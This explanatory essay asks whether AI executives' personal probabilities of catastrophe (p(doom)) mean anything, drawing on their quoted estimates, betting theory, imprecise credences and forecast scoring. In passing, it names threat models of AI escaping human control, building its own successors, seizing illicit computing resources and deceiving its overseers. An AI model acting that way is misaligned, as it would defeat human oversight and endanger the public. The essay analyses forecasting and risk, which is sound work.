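# Are AI executives' personal estimates of catastrophe meaningful enough to owe the public?

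## What have AI executives said when asked for the odds of catastrophe?

Interviewers regularly ask executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe. Some give a percentage, but others refuse. On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for the percentage chance that AI will wipe out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), Altman called the odds "very low" but would not give a number, or even a range, when pressed. He explained that anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

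Altman did acknowledge the danger in 2023, when he signed a public statement that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, also signed it, according to *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). Amodei has since given figures for the odds of catastrophe, but Altman has not. Altman's answer may be more honest or only less informative, depending on what such a figure means.

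The figure, nicknamed p(doom), is a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A, but "doom" has no agreed meaning. A complete statement would be P(E by T | C), the probability that event E happens by date T given conditions C, such as somebody building an AI far more capable than people. Speakers seldom specify all three. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defines the term as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, which gives an event but no date.

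A p(doom) is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 is as confident in the claim as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A credence describes a person's state of mind given what they know, unlike a failure rate, which an engineer can find by counting broken valves. Two people can therefore hold different credences in the same claim without either making an arithmetic mistake. However, each person's credences in a claim and in its negation must add up to 1.

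In a July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called it "hugely uncertain" what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off and how controllable they will be (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Any probability of catastrophe would have to rest on assumptions about all three. He was describing deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of events or the probabilities to put into it. A roulette player, by contrast, cannot tell where the ball will land but knows how many pockets the wheel has and that each is equally likely.

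### The answers on record

Amodei has been the most willing to give figures. Oreskovic (2023) quoted him in July 2023 putting the risk at "maybe 10% or 20%". When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a Washington conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance of things going very badly and a 75% chance of their going very well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Axios and *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, by Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2026), also attribute to him a range of 10–25% that dates from 2023.

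The estimate attributed to Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, is less well documented. Axios puts it as high as 20% and Shontell puts it between 10% and 20%, but neither says when or where he gave it. Axios does quote a July 2025 remark, in which Musk gave no number. He said that AI would most likely be good, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. "Most likely" is consistent with any probability of a bad outcome below 50%.

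Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, answered the question on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025. He said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios, but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Axios summarises his reasoning as being that the higher the risk, the more likely humanity is to rally to prevent the catastrophe.

Hassabis of Google DeepMind refuses on principle to give a number. In February 2024 he told the podcast *Hard Fork* that it made no sense to put a probability on the risk. He took the disagreement about it between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern AI, as a sign that nobody knows, and would say only that the risk was not zero. In July 2025 he gave Fridman a different reason, that a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there".

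Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune in August 2026 that the chance of human extinction was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Royle also asked her about Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036, and she doubted it, saying that nobody can really predict what the future looks like. This counts in her favour, because a person who distrusts all long-range forecasts about AI has a consistent reason to withhold this one. Altman's position is harder to defend on that score, since the same article reports his forecast that college graduates will be taking well-paid jobs in space within ten years.

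Altman's answers have also varied the most. In 2015 he said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the line. Taken literally, it puts the probability above one half. But it sounds like a quip, so it would be unwise to compare it with his "very low" of 2026 and conclude that his estimate has fallen sharply.

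The subject came back in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, put the odds of extinction at more than one in ten, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The same week, Altman told Fortune that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not (Shontell, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that when asked whether there was in fact a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how such an estimate could be made.

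These two answers are hard to reconcile. Insisting that OpenAI has not run a 10% risk means placing the risk from OpenAI's own work below 10%, and someone with no idea how to estimate the risk has no basis for that ceiling. Altman could reply that he cannot tell 3% from 0.3% but is sure that both 10% and 20% are too high. That would be a sensible belief, but it is also a range, which he declined to give in July.

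The table collects the answers. Quotation marks enclose a speaker's own words, and the rest is paraphrase or press report.

| Speaker and date | Answer | Event meant | Time frame | Reason or comment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None | None | Afifi-Sabet |
| Amodei, July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None | It is "incumbent on us" to prevent it | Oreskovic |
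| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | p(doom) | None | None | Axios; Shontell |
| Hassabis, February 2024 | Not zero; no number | Risk from AI | None | Leading experts disagree | *Hard Fork* interview |
| Pichai, 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom) scenarios | None | People will rally as the risk grows | Axios |
| Musk, occasion unclear | Up to 20%; 10–20% | AI destroys the world | None | None | Axios; Shontell |
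| Hassabis, July 2025 | "definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Civilisation destroys itself (the interviewer's wording) | None | A number implies precision that is not there | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Frankness about the dangers helps to avoid them | Axios |
| Altman, July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None | He cannot predict the future that well | TMZ |
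| Ibrahim, August 2026 | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | None | Anything more is "just me guessing" | Royle |
| Altman, September 2026 | No odds; a 10% risk is unacceptable | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | He does not know how anyone could make the estimate | Shontell; Reuters |

Since September, both Altman and Amodei have talked more about what to do than about odds. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman holds that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can control and monitor the system and that it follows human intent. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman has supported that call, according to Shontell's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (2026).

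On 30 November, Amodei and Altman each published an essay. Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A chief concern, he wrote, was that AI may soon build its own successors without human involvement. Altman proposed limits on how far the intelligence of AI may exceed that of people, to be loosened as confidence in safety grows. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes both essays. Decisions like these are some evidence of how seriously a speaker takes the danger, and they demand more of the speaker than a remark on a podcast, but a six-week delay can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

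### Answers to different questions

These people are hard to rank from most to least worried, partly because only one row of the table gives a time frame. That row is Hinton's, who has put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, according to Royle. Two people who both say "10%" may be expressing very different degrees of alarm if they have different periods in mind. If the risk is the same every year, a total of 10% over thirty years works out at about 0.35% a year, while 10% over the four years or so to the end of the decade works out at about 2.6% a year, more than seven times as much.

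The events these odds refer to vary just as widely, and even a single answer can be interpreted in different ways. Amodei gave his 25% in reply to a question about p(doom), which Axios explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Royle also takes the 25% to concern "our existence". But TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets it more broadly, as covering existential risks, threats to the systems that society depends on, and serious misuse of AI.

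Amodei's figures give the broad reading some support. His 25% and 75% add up to 100%, so they leave no separate category for a merely disappointing future. Taken literally, the 25% covers every outcome short of a very good one, and extinction could account for nearly all of it or hardly any. He may have been speaking in round numbers, but either way, his figures don't give a probability of extinction.

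Pichai appears to use "underlying" risk to mean the danger before people respond to it, and his optimism is about the response. To use invented figures, if the underlying risk were 40% and humanity had a three-in-four chance of averting it, the remaining risk would be 10%. So Pichai could call the risk "pretty high" and still have a lower p(doom) than Amodei. Two speakers' estimates can also differ because one assumes that superintelligent AI will arrive and the other allows for the chance that it will not. A 20% risk if it arrives, combined with an even chance that it does, gives 10% overall, leaving aside any danger from weaker systems.

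Altman's "very low" estimate was for AI wiping out humanity, which is only part of what he fears. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Altman named two ways for AI to go very badly. Humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. Either could happen without human extinction, so Altman might think extinction very unlikely and some other disaster fairly likely. He and Amodei look like opposites in the table, but they may not disagree at all.

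The answers also vary in form. Amodei gave a range in 2023 and a single number in 2025. Musk also gave a range, if press reports are accurate. Pichai, Hassabis, Ibrahim and, in July 2026, Altman used phrases instead of numbers. In September, Altman gave no estimate when Fortune offered him a figure to accept or reject.

These phrases differ in how much they convey. "Not zero" rules out only one value, and someone who put the odds at one in a billion could say it truthfully. "Non-negligible" implies that the risk is large enough to act on. "Very low" and "pretty high" indicate a direction, but both depend on the speaker's standard, so Altman and Pichai could have the same number in mind. A 2% chance of rain is very low, but a 2% chance of human extinction is extraordinarily high by the standards people apply to aircraft or power stations.

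### Three complaints about the numbers

Executives who decline to give a number, and critics who wish other executives would stop giving one, tend to treat their objections as a single objection. There are at least three, and evidence for one may not support another.

One complaint is that the estimates are unreliable because they come from a method, or from people, with no demonstrated ability to get such things right. Altman's remark about needing to be better at predicting the future is an example, as is Hassabis's point that Hinton and LeCun disagree. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the use of these figures in policy for the same reason. One can test the complaint by checking whether the forecasters have done well on questions whose answers are now known, and whether well-informed people converge when they exchange arguments. No one can have a track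 record of predicting human extinction, so the evidence has to come from other questions, and somebody must then argue that skill on those questions carries over to this one.

An estimate is arbitrary if its speaker has no reason to choose that number over another. If nothing the speaker knows favours 25% over 5% or 50%, the choice is a matter of mood or habit. Ibrahim's "just me guessing" expresses this worry, as does Altman's reply that he did not know how an estimate could be made. A track record doesn't settle whether an estimate is arbitrary, because a guess can turn out right and a careful calculation from a mistaken model can turn out wrong. It would help to see the premises, how the number follows from them, and how much it would move if a premise changed. None of the figures in the table comes with any of this. Amodei's estimate went from "maybe 10% or 20%" to 25% two years later,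 and he doesn't explain the change in either quotation.

In July 2025, Hassabis objected that a number misleads. Whether it does depends on how listeners interpret it. Even an excellent estimate could mislead if the public mistook a considered opinion for a measurement, while a poor one might not if the speaker made its weak basis clear and people understood the warning. Only a study of what audiences come to believe can settle this, and it would also have to test alternatives such as "very low", which people may misunderstand as badly as 25%.

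Hassabis's reason for withholding a single figure is that it would sound too exact. That alone doesn't justify withholding a range, because a speaker can give a wide one and say how little evidence supports it. Altman's reason of September 2026 applies to ranges too. If nobody knows how to make the estimate, a range has no better basis than a single number, and neither does "very low".

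## Can a personal probability mean anything when nothing like the event has happened?

Altman's reply that he did not know how anyone could estimate the odds of extinction makes sense if a probability is a frequency. In 1662, John Graunt found from London parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that anyone could check this figure by repeating his sums. Nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count, and nobody would be left to record an extinction.

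In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently defined probability in a way that doesn't require past cases. They treated it as a person's degree of belief in a claim, measured by what that person would bet on it.

### Belief measured by bets

Ramsey set out his version in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He wrote that the established way to measure a belief was to offer the person a bet and find the lowest odds they would accept. He thought this method sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less the more money a person has, and because some people like betting more than others. His own method replaced money with any outcomes the person cared about. It also covered ordinary actions, since someone who goes to the station is in effect betting that the train will run.

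In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) defined a person's probability for an event in terms of money, as the rate p at which they would swap a guaranteed sum, pS, for a sum S payable only if the event happens. Because S may be negative, the person must be as ready to sell the bet as to buy it, and so has no reason to quote a price that is too low or too high. For somebody whose credence in rain at noon tomorrow is x, a bet that pays £1 if it rains then has an expected payoff of x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0, or £x, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. A person who would pay at most 30p for that bet therefore has a credence of 0.3.

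The prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose an executive would pay $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe, and $85 for one that pays $100 if it does not. The two tickets cost $110 and exactly one will pay out, so the executive is certain to lose $10. De Finetti argued that credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1 to avoid guaranteed losses like this. Amodei's 25% and 75% meet this requirement, but so would 2% and 98%, or 90% and 10%, because it only concerns how a person's beliefs relate to one another.

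According to the philosopher Berkovitz, de Finetti denied that personal probabilities are guesses about objective ones, because he thought no objective interpretation of probability made sense. If de Finetti was right, Altman misunderstood the question. A reporter who asks for his p(doom) is asking how confident he is, and he can answer without discovering any quantity in the world. Altman could fairly object that the public wants to know how great the danger is rather than how confident he feels.

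### A wager on the end of the world

Two people can bet on human extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist first, since nobody could collect afterwards. Suppose someone with a 20% credence in extinction by a certain date takes $100 now and promises to repay R dollars if everyone survives. They think there is an 80% chance of having to repay, so, ignoring interest, they break even when 100 = 0.8 × R. They should therefore agree to repay up to 100/0.8 = $125. For a credence of p, the limit is 100/(1 − p) dollars. Amodei's 25% would make it about $133 if his figure had been for extinction and had come with a date.

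The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date, or if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. No executive has defined doom this precisely when giving odds on it.

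If we ignore interest, the formula says that promising $200 in return for $100 makes sense only for someone whose credence is at least 50%. Caplan pointed out that $100 would double anyway over the bet's thirteen years at 5.5% a year after inflation, so he saw himself as mainly betting that interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky discounts future money at 2% a year, his break-even credence falls to about 35%.

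In the comments under the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner pointed out that nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Anyone who could borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation would therefore do better with an ordinary loan than with Caplan's terms, however sure they were of doom.

Yudkowsky said he made the bet because he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he hoped to use Caplan's luck to benefit the human race. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so the best-known wager on doom is a poor guide to how likely he thought doom was.

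A second bet is slightly more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colburn $250. Colburn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is intact on the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years implies an annual interest rate of about 19% or more. Few people would borrow on those terms if they were confident of having to repay, although a wish to publicise the danger could also explain why Colburn accepted.

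Caplan adds that pessimists who believed what they said would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This proves less than he suggests. A loan at 8% has an expected cost of only about 2% a year for someone who puts the chance of extinction within four years at 20%. But that person also sees an 80% chance of having to repay the whole debt, which is a good reason not to spend wildly.

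Real bets are therefore a crude way to measure a personal probability, but the definition doesn't require anyone to place one. An executive could say which terms, if any, would seem fair.

### When nobody can calculate the odds

The economist Frank Knight doubted that people could put a number on every belief about the future. In 1921 he distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk, because thousands of similar houses supply a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Someone starting an entirely new kind of business faces uncertainty. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that this distinction disappears on the betting account, because the odds at which a person would bet on any event yield a probability for it.

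John Maynard Keynes sided with Knight in 1937, the year *La prévision* appeared. He wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. If no one can calculate a probability for the price of copper, then surely no one can for the effects of a machine more intelligent than any human being.

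Keynes and de Finetti could agree that when a trader names a price for a bet on copper in 2046, the price shows how confident the trader is, but there is no scientific basis for calling it the correct price. They disagree about someone who cannot name a price. In the doomsday bet, an executive might gladly promise to repay $102, refuse to repay more than $143, and have no settled view about the sums in between. These limits correspond to credences of 2% and 30%. De Finetti's definition requires a single rate at which the executive would take either side of the bet, and this executive doesn't have one.

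### A range or a single number

Many philosophers think this executive is being reasonable. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If an onlooker had to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, 54% would seem no better an answer than 18% or 91%. A cleverer onlooker would do no better, because the evidence doesn't single out any number.

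The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that evidence like this calls for an imprecise credence, a degree of belief better represented by a range than by a single number. More exactly, Joyce represents the belief by the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. A range gives only the highest and lowest values in that set, so it leaves out some information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* stresses. Suppose every function in an executive's set makes catastrophe half as likely if companies slow down. The range might then be 2–30% without a slowdown and 1–15% with one. Although these ranges overlap, the executive can still say that slowing down would halve the risk.

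On Joyce's view, an executive who cannot choose between 2% and 30% should report the range and feel no pressure to pick a number inside it. Hassabis complains that a number sounds too precise, but Joyce's view concerns the belief as well as the wording. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that anyone who finds it silly for a friend to put the chance of rain at 0.50496847 has already accepted some imprecision and can only argue about how much. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people should sometimes decline even to say which of two outcomes is more likely. An executive at 2–30% can still say that survival is more likely, because every value in the range is below one half.

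Elga himself rejects probability ranges, at least for a perfectly rational person. His argument concerns someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The stakes in the table adapt his argument to a range of 2–30%. "Catastrophe" here has to mean an event after which the bets could still be paid.

| Bet | If there is a catastrophe | If there is none | Worth accepting if the credence is |
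|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lose $80 | Win $20 | Below 20% |
| Second | Win $90 | Lose $10 | Above 10% |
| Both together | Win $10 | Win $10 | Any number |

Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one of the bets, because every number is below 20% or above 10%. But an executive with a range seems permitted to turn down each bet, because the first looks bad at 30% and the second looks bad at 2%. Someone who turns down both gives up a guaranteed $10, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

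Elga then rejects three possible replies. The executive could bet as if the probability were 16%, the midpoint of the range, but that means acting on a precise number, which defeats the purpose of having a range. Refusing the first bet could narrow the executive's range, but a refusal is not evidence about AI. Or the executive could refuse the first bet and resolve to accept the second. Elga objects that the second bet offers the same money at the same odds whatever came before it, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

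That last objection seems hasty. People who stick to such plans end up $10 richer than people who don't, and money is all the person in the example cares about. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not established his case. Isaac Levi, an earlier defender of imprecision, accepted its consequences. He saw no obligation to apply the same probabilities to both decisions, and his theory can allow a rational person to refuse both bets.

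Giving a range also moves some of the arbitrariness to the end points, because somebody who says 2–30% must explain why it isn't 1–35%. Ranges are hard to grade, too. A scoring rule grades probability forecasts once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) draw on a proof that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise forecasts. They conclude that Joyce cannot both judge credences by their accuracy and allow them to be imprecise.

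If Elga is right, an ideally rational executive would have a single number. But he says the evidence may permit more than one, so 2% and 30% could both be reasonable as long as the executive settled on one of them. His argument therefore doesn't support any particular figure, but it does show why not settling is a problem when there is a decision to make. An executive whose range for human extinction runs from 2% to 30% can't tell whether the risk is below the 10% that Altman calls unacceptable, and would have to narrow the range or adopt a further rule, such as acting on its highest value. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends tools other than probability for this kind of uncertainty.

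### Theories that fit the same evidence

The choice between 2% and 30% would matter less if evidence were steadily pushing everyone towards the same answer. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that it isn't, and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't settle on one. In the essay, a probability is canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance that a giant asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical because routine observations and the laws of motion push astronomers towards the same narrow estimate, even though they may start from different assumptions.

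The argument rests on Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence in one theory relative to another:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose the first theory implies that advanced AI will end in catastrophe and the second implies that it will not. A pessimist gives the first theory 30% and an optimist gives it 2%. Evidence a thousand times as likely under the first theory would move them to 99.8% and 95%, so their starting points would hardly matter. If the evidence were only 1.1 times as likely, they would move to 32% and 2.2%, about as far apart as before.

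The author contends that all the evidence about AI catastrophe so far is of the weak kind. Both theories predict increasingly capable AI systems and no catastrophe up to now, so another year without disaster fits both equally well. The likelihood ratio stays near 1, and people keep roughly the odds they started with.

Those starting odds depend in turn on which theory seems simpler, and people with different frameworks disagree about that. In a framework like Yudkowsky's, disaster naturally follows when a very powerful system has the wrong goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building such AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and in that framework a safe outcome may be the simpler theory. These are only illustrations of how the final percentage mostly reflects the framework a person began with.

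The author argues that averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, doesn't solve the problem, because a change of framework shifts the weight of whole families of theories at once. In an invented example, the risk is 80% under the gloomier family and 5% under the more hopeful one. Someone who gives the gloomier family 90% of the weight gets an average of 72.5%, while someone who gives it 10% gets 12.5%.

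Dramatic news may not bring estimates closer together either. The author imagines a new model that finds many previously unknown security flaws in software. One camp raises its estimate because it concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the shock to lead to regulation.

The essay also criticizes vague definitions of doom. If doom means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can establish that it has happened, because humanity might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into doomed and not doomed must stop at some point, so it will misjudge some of them. This is a problem for looser uses of p(doom), but not for a claim like the one in Caplan's bet, which anyone alive in January 2030 can easily check.

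A commenter on the essay gave the counterexample of a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. It would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable, since they can work out from physics what the collision would do. The commenter thought AI was similar, because people who argue about doom rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these.

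The author agreed about the planet, whose inhabitants face an unprecedented event but understand the mechanism that would cause it. For AI, the mechanism is in dispute, and more data can resolve it only if the rival theories predict different data.

This exchange shows that an event can have a well-founded probability even if it has never happened before. It leaves open whether the rival theories of AI predict the same things. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh people's starting assumptions is overstated, because it can't be true of every theory of doom. Suppose one theory puts the risk of extinction at 5% a year and another at 0.1%. After one safe year, the likelihood ratio of the first theory to the second is about 0.95, which is close to 1. After fifty safe years it is about 0.08, so the evidence favours the safer theory by roughly twelve to one.

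The author's point does hold for theories in which the danger begins only when AI passes some threshold of ability. Quiet years before that threshold shouldn't reassure us. But such a theory usually has other consequences that people can check sooner, for example that AI systems will deceive their overseers more often as they become more capable. The author replies that theorists can keep their account of the catastrophe and replace whichever parts fail to fit the present. They can, but a theory they have to revise after every surprise deserves less confidence than one that predicted those events.

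The author's own remedy also assumes that useful evidence is possible. The author proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that would precede a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Executives could make this kind of commitment even if they were unwilling to state a p(doom).

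### What the number reports

p(doom) is still meaningful. An executive who puts it at 2% and one who puts it at 30% believe different things, would accept different bets, and have reason to spend very different amounts on prevention. When Amodei says 25%, he reports a definite degree of belief, and listeners can ask whether his conduct fits it. But they learn little about the world from the number alone, because someone equally rational who started with a different theory could look at the same evidence and say 5%.

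A speaker who gave the reasoning behind the figure would tell listeners more. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which humanity has four layers of safety. Technical obstacles may keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, or society may stop its development. If both of those fail, the AI may have goals compatible with human survival, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have. If every layer has a 40% chance of failing, the probability of doom is about 2.6%, and if every layer has a 75% chance, it is about 32%. An optimist and a pessimist may therefore disagree only moderately about each layer, and a listener who knows the layers can look for evidence about each one.

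## How reliable are estimates of AI catastrophe?

People accept many estimates they can't check, such as a surgeon's odds of success, because the person giving them has often been right before. Nobody has that kind of record for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nothing else supports the estimates either. They object to governments using numbers nobody can justify to restrict what people may do, but they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and allow that companies may find them helpful.

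They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: pointing to similar past cases, deducing the estimate from a theory, or asking for trust in personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

### No past cases and no tested theory

A car insurer can define "similar drivers" in several sensible ways, but the resulting estimates of crash risk might differ by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which have historical precedents.

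People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that forecasting AI catastrophe differs from political forecasting only in degree, but the difference is large.

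A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Astronomers similarly use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have seen to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

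Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters have assumed that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, that only helps to predict when such a machine will arrive, not whether people could control it. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the questions that researchers still had to answer to build a rigorous numerical model of AI risk. The model with four layers of safety makes an estimate easier to inspect, but somebody still has to supply a probability for each layer.

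That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". De Finetti would have accepted most of that description, but a listener who cannot inspect the reasoning needs some evidence that the forecaster is good at making such estimates.

### Grading forecasts of rare events

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely will occur. Calibration alone is a low standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

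A scoring rule also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many events. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

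p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, so an error adds (f − p)² to the penalty on average. This is very little for rare events. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million has exaggerated the risk ten-thousandfold, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty, the same as saying a fair coin has a 51% chance of landing heads.

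Narayanan and Kapoor build a thought experiment on this weakness. Two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except for never going below 1%. Their forecasts differ only for the 1% of events that are less likely than that, so the average gap between their Brier scores is:

∫ (0.01 − p)² dp, from p = 0 to p = 0.01, = 0.01³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

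A forecaster who systematically overestimates very unlikely events scores only slightly worse than a perfect forecaster, and luck outweighs the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that nobody could detect the overestimation from the forecaster's record.

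The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, so one of them may get easier questions. If both answer the same questions, they receive identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance is roughly (1.645 × standard deviation ÷ average gap)², where the standard deviation measures how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question.

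| Test | Average gap per question | Standard deviation of the difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different events | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | About 2 trillion |
| Same events | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | About 80,000 |
| Same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | About 800 |

Eighty thousand questions is still far more than any forecaster has answered on a subject like this. The best-known tournament on threats to humanity asked 172. But a tester who asked only about rare events would need about 800 questions, and perhaps four of the events would happen. Such a test would be laborious but possible, so Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the statistical problem.

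Their other objection to track records is stronger. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens. Similarly, a test on 800 unlikely events in business and politics could reveal a tendency to overestimate small risks, but it would not show that the people who passed it understood AI.

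Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in some circles. They add that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range.

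This last argument is weaker, because such a rule rewards reporting the average of the range, weighted by how plausible each value seems, as they say in a footnote. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, should report about 1%. That is a hundred times the value they consider most likely, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the price at which they should bet.

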